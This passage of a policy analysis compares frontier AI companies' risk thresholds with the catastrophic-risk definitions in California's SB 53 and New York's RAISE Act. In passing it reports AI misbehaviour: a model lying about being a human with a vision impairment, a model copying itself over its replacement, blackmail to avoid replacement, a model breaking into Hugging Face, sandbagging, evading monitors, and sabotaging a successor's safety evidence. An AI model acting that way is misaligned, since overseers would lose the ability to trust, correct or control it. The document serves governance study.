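None of these has its own High or Critical threshold, but some still affect what OpenAI must do. If a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful ends. If testers suspect sandbagging, OpenAI must find a way around it or assume a conservative upper limit for the model's real ability. If there is evidence of autonomous replication, OpenAI plans to make autonomous replication a Tracked Category.

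Anthropic made a similar distinction in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for AI research, but not for cyber operations, which it listed as an ability to investigate further. OpenAI already had a cyber threshold at that time.

Google DeepMind's frameworks are based on Critical Capability Levels, the abilities that call for its strictest mitigations. In an April 2026 addition to an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. OpenAI uses the same words differently. Its "Tracked" categories are its most serious ones, and "Critical" is the higher of its two levels, above "High." A Google "critical" level in biology can describe roughly the ability that OpenAI calls High.

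### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical capabilities as those that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Each Tracked Category has its own version of both definitions.

In **biology and chemistry**, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated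 or new biological threat without human intervention.

Anthropic's lower threshold in version 2.2 was close to OpenAI's High. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The upper threshold concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. A model that helped such a programme work much faster on a known weapon could cross this threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical, which requires something new or fully automated.

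Google DeepMind's version 3.0 referred to actors with low to medium resources and required the model's help to lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so its threshold included a judgement about the likely outcome. OpenAI makes that judgement earlier, when it writes the threat model for a category, so its tests only have to establish what the model can do.

In **cybersecurity**, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and execute new attack strategies against well-defended targets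 when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold.

Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, archived by AGORA, aimed to keep the risk of "catastrophic outcomes" within tolerable levels. It started from specific outcomes and described scenarios that could lead to them. One scenario was the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. Meta called the risk critical if the model would uniquely enable a scenario, and high if it would only give significant help towards it. The current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which was not a separate area in the earlier text.

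In **AI research**, the thresholds are based on the speed of progress. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their position in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI defines this as either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

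Anthropic's version 2.2 measured acceleration through "effective" training compute, which combines training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic estimated that this quantity had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024 for the most capable models. A model would cross the upper threshold if it could cause two years of such growth in one year, which is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold and which Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000-fold. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

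If both companies' estimates of past progress were right, Anthropic's threshold required the pace to double and OpenAI's a fivefold increase. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured an input across the industry's leading models, while OpenAI measures the time between generations of its own. OpenAI calls its fivefold figure a "lagging indicator", so the acceleration would already have happened by the time anyone could confirm it. OpenAI's other indicator, a superhuman research agent, should appear earlier but is harder to define.

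**Loss of control** has the least settled thresholds. Google DeepMind introduced levels for a model's ability to undermine human control, then merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one domain in version 3.1, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review. The merger makes some sense because a model that can do AI research unaided also has more chances to interfere with its own oversight.

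xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits on model behaviour. xAI aimed for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. For loss of control, it aimed for a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on the MASK test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The first limit measures how well refusals work, so a very capable model could meet it. OpenAI's framework would still rate the same model High, because OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses. The xAI limits are easier for an outsider to check, but they give little information about how dangerous the model would be if someone got past its safeguards.

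### What crossing a threshold requires

OpenAI must not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. In biology and cybersecurity, the company must protect the model against theft and have defences against misuse before external release. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, because it might be able to bypass the company's monitoring. For AI self-improvement, High requires only the security controls against theft.

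At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For all three categories, it committed to halting further development at that threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text does not contain that standard. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

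At OpenAI, staff compile a model's test results into a Capabilities Report, and an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. A second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee oversees the decision. The process applies to new frontier models, to powerful agents that only employees use, and to major changes such as letting outsiders download a model's weights.

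OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. This clause addresses the gap between a 2021 baseline and the current market. It gives OpenAI some flexibility, but it makes the safeguards attached to a threshold depend partly on other companies' conduct.

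Since July 2026, OpenAI has added requirements through separate announcements. During testing that month, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires classifiers to check every token (a word or part of a word) during reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The classifiers should raise an alert within 30 minutes and add about 20% to computing costs. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra.

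OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear regulators expect, as an aspiration and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release, with no live internet access during frontier training. These rules apply at stages of development, so they can cover a model that has not crossed any threshold.

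*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how Anthropic's original policy paired each capability level with required mitigations, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.4 of the policy covers those levels in an appendix. Its main sections contain recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap for Anthropic, and rules for published Risk Reports, including redactions and external review. An assessor could previously look up a level and check the matching safeguards, but now has to read a Risk Report's argument.

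Google DeepMind's September 2025 post describes a review before external launch when a model reaches a relevant critical capability level, in which the company must show in detail how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The company extended these reviews to large internal deployments for its machine-learning research thresholds, because a model could do damage there before any customer used it. Google also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold. The outside review of version 3.1 welcomed its new capability levels and stricter security standard, but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

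Version 1.1 of Meta's framework called for Meta to stop developing a model if it found critical risk. If it found high risk, it would withhold release until mitigations reduced the risk to moderate. xAI's August 2025 framework provided for stronger safeguards against requests that could lead to mass violence, but allowed exceptions for some vetted, highly trusted users. Those exceptions make sense for safety testing, but they also make the safeguards depend partly on the vetting process.

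### Stated sizes of harm

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition still stands, as OpenAI has not yet published its rewrite of the framework. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, used the same dollar range but referred only to severe harm or death for "many individuals". Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

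If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's definition requires about 40 times as many casualties as the statutory threshold and 200 times as much damage in dollars. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size, and noted that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

xAI's figure has a more complicated history. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, focused on user requests that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. xAI (2025) repeated the wording in its August framework. The figure marked the requests that mattered most to the company and did not set the outer limit of everything the framework covered.

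In December, xAI (2025) wrote that its new framework covered "Catastrophic Risk as defined in" SB 53. SB 53 requires later editions to cover the same definition, so xAI can no longer leave a risk out of its framework because it threatens only 70 people. The 100-death figure is best cited as xAI's figure from its 2025 risk management documents.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concerns "severe risks" from high-impact capabilities, and Meta's current framework concerns "severe, large-scale outcomes". Neither company puts a number on these harms when introducing its framework.

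### Separate documents for SB 53

OpenAI keeps its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, separate from its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). It published the latter on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and also uses it as the public summary it provides under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

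OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of harm, at more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The figures are part of a wider definition of "systemic" risk that also covers the European rules. For harm to people, the framework mentions only fatalities, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

The categories also differ. The four categories match the list in the European code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation returns a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. Nuclear and radiological threats share a category with biological and chemical threats, although OpenAI still mainly builds safeguards against the biological and chemical ones. AI self-improvement, which has its own category in the Preparedness Framework, becomes one possible source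 of loss of control.

Each category except manipulation has three tiers. In CBRN, Tier 2 repeats the High threshold for helping novices, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. In cyber, Tier 3 also matches Critical, and Tier 2 closely follows High but refers to substantial help for small organisations. Readers can therefore usually match a cyber or biological rating in one document to its equivalent in the other.

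Loss of control is harder to turn into thresholds, and OpenAI calls its tiers for this risk exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement. A Tier 2 model has roughly the effect of a human expert doing complex, sustained work and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, where it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand.

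The two documents also cover different models. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions in California or the EU, mainly after release, but it also covers some internal uses where a model might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal computing threshold, so a smaller model with an unexpected jump in ability could fall under it alone. Under the governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out.

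Anthropic made the same separation earlier, in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The compliance framework covers CBRN threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control and cyber offence, a category that version 2.2 of the voluntary policy left without a threshold. xAI instead declared, also in December 2025, that its one framework complied with SB 53. For any other developer, an assessor should look for a similar statement before assuming that its best-known safety document is also the one it uses to comply with the law.

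The table lists each developer's latest version. A date in the last two columns marks wording from an earlier one.

| Developer and document | Version | Categories | Stated size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
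| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | More than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | CBRN weapons; AI research (May 2025) | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (September 2023) |
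| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | "Severe risks" |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, 8 April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | 30 June 2026 | Malicious use; loss of control (December 2025) | Includes SB 53's definition (December 2025); more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion (August 2025) |

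## Matching the legal definition to developers' categories

An assessor can't match a developer's category to one part of the legal definition, because a category often contains some risks that meet the definition and others that don't. For example, cybersecurity includes attacks in which hackers approve a model's every step and attacks in which they leave it to work alone, but only the unattended attacks can be catastrophic risks in the legal sense. A useful comparison table therefore lists scenarios instead of categories. Each scenario should specify who acts, what the model does, how closely anyone supervises it and how much harm one incident could cause.

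### Building the table

For each scenario, the assessor applies the seven questions of the statutory definition, then checks whether the developer has committed to test for the relevant ability and to add safeguards at some threshold. The assessor then marks the scenario "both", "law only", "framework only" or "neither". The table below adds "unsettled" where a developer names or studies a danger but has no firm threshold for it.

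The result can depend on which of a developer's documents is compared with the law. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. OpenAI likewise warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its Frontier Governance Framework. A "law only" mark shows a difference in priorities if the document is voluntary, but it may show a legal problem if the company has named the document as its frontier AI framework, because SB 53 requires that framework to address catastrophic risk.

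Vague wording can make a row hard to mark. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the scores may be out of date. An assessor who finds a vague word should still write down how they interpreted it when marking the row.

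The table marks twelve scenarios against OpenAI's two documents. It assumes that each risk is foreseeable and material and that the model contributes materially to the harm.

| Scenario | Legal definition | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known nerve agent with a model's help; a release could kill 300 people | Covered if the help is expert-level | Both | Both |
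| An experienced chemist uses a model to make the same agent six months sooner | Covered if the help is expert-level | Law only | Both (lowest tier) |
| A model gives expert-level help with a radiological device that could make a $2 billion business district unusable | Covered | Both (unsettled) | Both (unsettled) |
| A novice gets a weapons protocol from a model; a scientist published the same protocol online in 2024 | Excluded | Framework only | Framework only |
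| A model with only a general goal works alone and does $3 billion of damage to a power grid | Covered | Both | Both |
| Hackers use a model to find and exploit the grid's weaknesses but approve every step | Not covered | Framework only | Framework only |
| A model evades its developer's control and causes 60 deaths | Covered | Both (unsettled) | Both (unsettled) |
| A model hides its abilities during tests and nobody is hurt | Not covered by itself | Framework only (unsettled) | Framework only (unsettled) |
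| A model working alone tricks one bank into transferring $1.5 billion | Covered | Law only | Both (unsettled) |
| A model makes AI research five times faster for several months | Not covered | Framework only | Framework only |
| A covert campaign written by a model swings a national election | Not covered | Neither | Framework only (unsettled) |
| 5,000 unconnected criminals each use a model to steal $1 million | Not covered | Neither | Neither |

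### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The legal definition requires a model's help to be "expert-level", no matter who receives it. OpenAI's thresholds depend mostly on the recipient. The High threshold concerns novices, while the Critical threshold concerns experts who could develop something new, or a model that can do the whole job itself. The law and the frameworks therefore both cover a novice who makes a nerve agent with help that otherwise only a specialist could give, and an expert who designs a new pathogen.

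The legal definition and OpenAI's categories diverge when a model helps an expert make a known weapon faster. Suppose an experienced chemist already knows how to make a nerve agent, and a model solves a production problem that would have taken her six months. If a release could kill 300 people, that help could meet the legal definition. But it doesn't show that the model has reached OpenAI's High threshold, because the chemist isn't a novice, or its Critical threshold, because the agent isn't new. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI puts help that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of its three tiers. Its examples for that tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which a regulator could plausibly call expert-level.

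Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. One threshold covers help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. Another covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Neither clearly covers a state programme that works much faster on a known weapon, which the upper threshold in version 2.2 could have covered.

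OpenAI and Anthropic could defend this gap by arguing that experts are few and need a model's help least. A model that can help an expert past a difficult step can often help a novice too, so it may already have crossed the lower threshold and triggered its safeguards. This defence fails if the novice's main obstacle is practical skill. A model might do little for someone who can't handle toxic chemicals safely and still save an expert months of work. An assessor who relied on a test showing that the model didn't help novices would then miss a risk that meets the legal definition.

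Both laws name nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI only studies them under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, whereas version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

The secrecy and physical barriers that OpenAI cites are real obstacles to a nuclear weapon, and a threshold that testers can't measure could give false reassurance. But those obstacles are much weaker for a radiological device, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Such a device might kill few people, but contamination could cause more than $1 billion in property losses, enough to meet the legal definition. A developer that doesn't test for radiological risk should therefore explain why it considers the risk immaterial.

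The legal exclusion for publicly accessible information and OpenAI's "net new" test both discount knowledge that people could get without the model, but they use different baselines. The exclusion has no fixed date, while OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. If a scientist published a dangerous protocol online in 2024, a model that repeats it falls within the legal exclusion. The same help could still count towards OpenAI's High threshold, because a novice in 2021 could not have found the protocol.

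The legal baseline may also move as AI-written text spreads. If someone posts a chatbot's weapons instructions on an ordinary website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and developers could claim the exclusion for any model that repeats the instructions. A regulator would probably object that lawmakers did not intend this, but the wording does not prevent it. A baseline fixed at a date, such as 2021, avoids this problem but is harder to apply, because estimating what a novice could have done then takes specialists and perhaps a controlled trial, whereas a court can check whether a document is public.

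Some weapons risks fall outside both the laws and the frameworks because of the type of model that creates them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Such a specialised system is not a foundation model, so it cannot be a frontier model. The laws would apply only if a frontier model did part of the work, for example by running the system for a user and interpreting the results. The assessor would then have to decide whether the frontier model's part was material.

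### Cyberattacks

The legal definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out unsupervised, so it leaves out attacks that people run with a model's help, even if the damage reaches $3 billion. OpenAI's cyber offence category includes both kinds of attack. One of its examples is "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which mainly describes helping people carry out attacks.

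An assessor therefore needs to know how a model reached a cyber threshold. A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold by automating whole operations can probably run one unattended, so it may well pose a catastrophic risk under the legal definition. A model that reaches High only by finding and exploiting flaws may still depend on people to choose targets, move through the victim's network and decide what to destroy. In that case, its most likely misuse falls outside the definition. A Critical rating is a stronger sign of catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because it requires a model that works without human intervention or needs only a general goal.

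A developer can't dismiss a High rating merely because most users supervise their models. Its tests of what a model can do don't show how closely a criminal will supervise it. The definition may apply if somebody could foreseeably leave the model to attack alone and the result could exceed the harm threshold. It may also apply when people carry out part of the attack themselves. For example, if people break into a software supplier and a model then spreads malicious code to hundreds of the supplier's customers over an unattended weekend, the unsupervised part is itself a cyberattack and may be enough for the incident to qualify.

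The argument for leaving out assisted attacks is that including them would burden developers and make the law less certain. Ordinary security software also helps attackers, and defenders use the same techniques to find flaws in their own systems. If the definition covered any assistance, developers might have to treat much routine debugging as potentially catastrophic. The drawback of the exclusion is that the law doesn't cover a danger that developers take seriously in their frameworks, even though a victim loses the same $3 billion whether or not a criminal approved each step.

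The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's explanation of the cyber provision is broader than the provision itself. Its staff wrote that a frontier model can write the code for a virus and can find exploitable weaknesses autonomously. But writing a virus for a human who then carries out the attack doesn't meet the final definition. The required risk summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave such attacks out of its filings to Cal OES and DIGIT while rating the same model High in its own framework.

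### Loss of control and autonomous crime

The legal definition requires foreseeable mass harm, so a model's escape alone does not meet it, even one like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. Developers also look for earlier signs, such as the sandbagging and self-replication in OpenAI's research categories, which a model could show without hurting anyone.

Most of the evidence that California lawmakers considered was of this kind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that blocks bots, and claimed to be a human with a vision impairment. In another experiment, a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated in a test that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. The committee's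 staff also acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about how dangerous such behaviour is.

That disagreement supports the harm requirement. If deception alone met the definition, developers and courts would need a reliable test for deception, and a model cheating at chess in a laboratory could lead to a legal dispute. The drawback is that a developer can observe worrying behaviour long before anyone can connect it to 51 casualties. Other provisions of the laws partly make up for this. A framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and some deception is reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

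The single-incident rule also fits sabotage badly. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Suppose a model working inside an AI company corrupts the safety evidence for its successor, and the successor causes a disaster two years later. The sabotage kills nobody when it happens. An assessor could still count the disaster under the definition if the successor evaded control, but would struggle to show that the sabotage and the deaths were part of one incident.

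A framework's mark for loss of control can overstate the protection the developer offers. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' mitigations for this risk were "vastly underdeveloped" and that their frameworks typically described open research directions.

The laws list four crimes that an unsupervised model might commit, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for them. If a model working alone tricked one bank into transferring $1.5 billion, the theft could meet the legal definition without involving any of the framework's Tracked Categories.

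OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places autonomous crime under loss of control, but the category fits poorly. A fraudster who tells an obedient model to steal and then leaves it unsupervised has not lost control of it. OpenAI bases its loss-of-control tiers on how well a model carries out complex projects and evades monitoring, so a model in the lowest tier could still be very good at defrauding people. Testing how well a model can commit fraud without supervision would match the legal wording more closely.

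Developers could reply that human gangs already commit fraud on a large scale and that banks can sometimes recover stolen money. Those points could justify leaving fraud out of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because fraud might fail its "net new" test or its test for instantaneous or irremediable harm. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the same points could help show that a particular risk is not material, but theft is still one of the crimes the laws list.

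### Automated AI research and harmful manipulation

Neither law lists automated AI research. A model could speed up OpenAI's research enough to cross the Critical threshold for self-improvement, but faster research alone would not injure anyone or damage property, so it would not meet the legal definition.

Anthropic tracks automated research because faster progress in AI could make all the other threats develop very quickly. The company also mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

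A company can plan for the indirect danger of AI speeding up research more easily than a legislature can define it. Officials would have trouble telling dangerous acceleration from a productive year of research, and faster research can also bring large benefits. But if the legal definition leaves this danger out, a state may receive no assessment of a change that could make every other risk grow faster. A developer would have to report on it only if using the research model internally also created a catastrophic risk, for example because the model could escape and cause mass harm.

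Harmful manipulation is not a separate category in the legal definition either. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a secret experiment in which chatbots posed as real people to change Reddit users' minds, and its staff warned that such practices could undermine democratic institutions if they became widespread. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

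Harm from manipulation would be hard to count in casualties or dollars because investigators can rarely attribute either to a change in public opinion. Rules about persuasive political text would probably also face free-speech challenges. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is reasonable for influence operations on its own service, but the company can't monitor a model the same way once outsiders can download its weights. The legal definition still covers manipulation that is part of a listed crime, such as a fraud by an unsupervised model that takes more than $1 billion in a single incident.

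The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is organised by domain. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the July 2025 code names four areas, the same four that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses. Companies that sign the code commit to defining risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that current models have not reached. They must also estimate when they might develop a model that passes the highest tier. This approach can cover manipulation and human-run cyberattacks without anyone first having to establish how many people an incident would hurt. However, it leaves more room for argument over where a tier should begin than the figure of more than 50 people, which is the same for every company. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must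 show in another way that they meet the EU AI Act's binding obligations.

### Harms between the legal threshold and developers' thresholds

Developers set higher severity thresholds than the law does, so some harms count as catastrophic only under the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at harm to thousands of people, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. Depending on the document, "catastrophic risk" can therefore refer to events that differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands.

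The gap is narrower within the Tracked Categories than these figures suggest, because OpenAI judges severity when it chooses a category, not when it tests a model. For example, the safeguards that follow a High rating for chemical weapons can also prevent an attack that would kill 300 people.

The difference in size matters again when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are good enough, because it measures them against the risk of harm to thousands of people. Safeguards might reliably stop a group from making a chemical agent in bulk but let a persistent user make enough to kill 200 people. OpenAI could accept those safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, even though 200 deaths would be well above the legal threshold. An assessor should therefore judge the safeguards again, using 51 casualties as the measure.

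OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework largely closes this gap by using a lower figure, although that figure counts only deaths. The framework's definition also includes other risks, so OpenAI could still treat a gas release that killed ten people and blinded 200 as severe harm.

A high threshold can help a company use its limited staff well, because preparing for a pandemic may take years and a long list of smaller dangers could distract the people doing that work. But some very large events then receive less attention than most people would expect. An attack that killed 400 people would be among the deadliest in most countries' history, yet it would fall below OpenAI's threshold of "thousands". A weakness of the lower legal threshold is that a developer may spend time documenting many marginal scenarios.

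### Harms that neither approach counts

Neither the legal definition nor OpenAI's risk categories cover damage that builds up through many small incidents. If 5,000 unconnected criminals each use a model to steal $1 million, the thefts total $5 billion, but none comes close to the legal threshold. OpenAI has no risk category for ordinary fraud in either of its frameworks, although its usage policies may prohibit it.

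Chin examines six kinds of catastrophic AI risk and notes that frontier developers typically assess three of them: CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. The legal definition also poorly fits the other three, which are gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. For example, if governments and companies slowly handed important decisions to AI systems, there might be no moment at which a model evaded control and no single incident to measure.

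Chin describes harm that several interacting AI agents cause together and nobody can trace to any one of them, and failures in which small faults combine across tightly connected systems. A minor disruption in a highly optimised supply chain could spread until the whole system collapsed, even if every part appeared to work as intended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised a related concern that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt healthcare or finance. However large these losses were, they would count only if a model also did one of the things listed in the definition.

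These omissions have a reasonable defence. A developer can hardly foresee the combined effect of thousands of unrelated users, and a court needs an identifiable act before it can assign responsibility. Other rules also still apply. The duties in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* add to a developer's duties under other laws, so the Act does not replace the law on fraud or negligence. Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address risks outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Those rules mostly address individual cases or a single company's products, so every case could receive attention without anyone measuring the combined effect.

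Fixed lists can also miss dangers that nobody has yet identified. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A developer can revise its own list quickly, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to add another kind of conduct. However, the fixed legal list gives companies more certainty about what they must assess.

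The $5 billion in accumulated losses would probably not appear in official reports either. From 2027, Cal OES must report each year, in anonymised and aggregated form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but probably none of the 5,000 thefts would be one.

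## Connecting casualty and dollar figures to model tests

Both laws let each large frontier developer choose its own capability thresholds, and neither provides a method for converting 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage into a test score. Each developer has to choose its own method, which will require some estimates that testing the model can't provide, such as how many people would try to misuse it.

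### From a scenario to a test score

A developer can make the connection in five steps:

1. Choose a scenario in which a single incident would exceed the legal harm threshold.
2. Estimate how likely that incident is without AI.
3. Estimate how much the model would add to that likelihood.
4. Find a test whose results track the addition.
5. Set the capability threshold at the score where the added risk becomes too large to accept without stronger safeguards.

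Suppose a developer is worried about small groups releasing a biological toxin in a crowded building. A successful release would kill or seriously injure about 80 people. Experts estimate that ten groups try each year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, so the yearly chance of at least one successful attack is about 1%. The developer then picks a test of practical laboratory problems and asks the experts how much a model with a given score would help these groups. All the figures are invented.

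| Model's test score | Each group's chance of success | Yearly chance of an attack if 10 groups try | Yearly chance of an attack if 40 groups try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or lower | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 3% | 11% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% | 33% |

If the developer will accept an increase of up to 2 percentage points in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and ten criminal groups try to cause one each year, the threshold should be a score of 60%. If 40 groups try, a model adds the same 2 points at a score of about 45%, so changing the assumed number of groups lowers the threshold by about 15 points.

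The legal figure of 50 casualties is used only in the first step, to decide which scenarios to include. The score then depends on the other estimates and on the 2-point limit, which the laws do not set.

### How likely a "material" risk must be

By choosing a limit, the developer is in effect deciding when a risk is "material". Most methods for deciding this start from expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. The table compares three hypothetical risks, assuming that each meets the rest of the legal definition and causes no nonfatal injuries.

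| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 6 | 20 |
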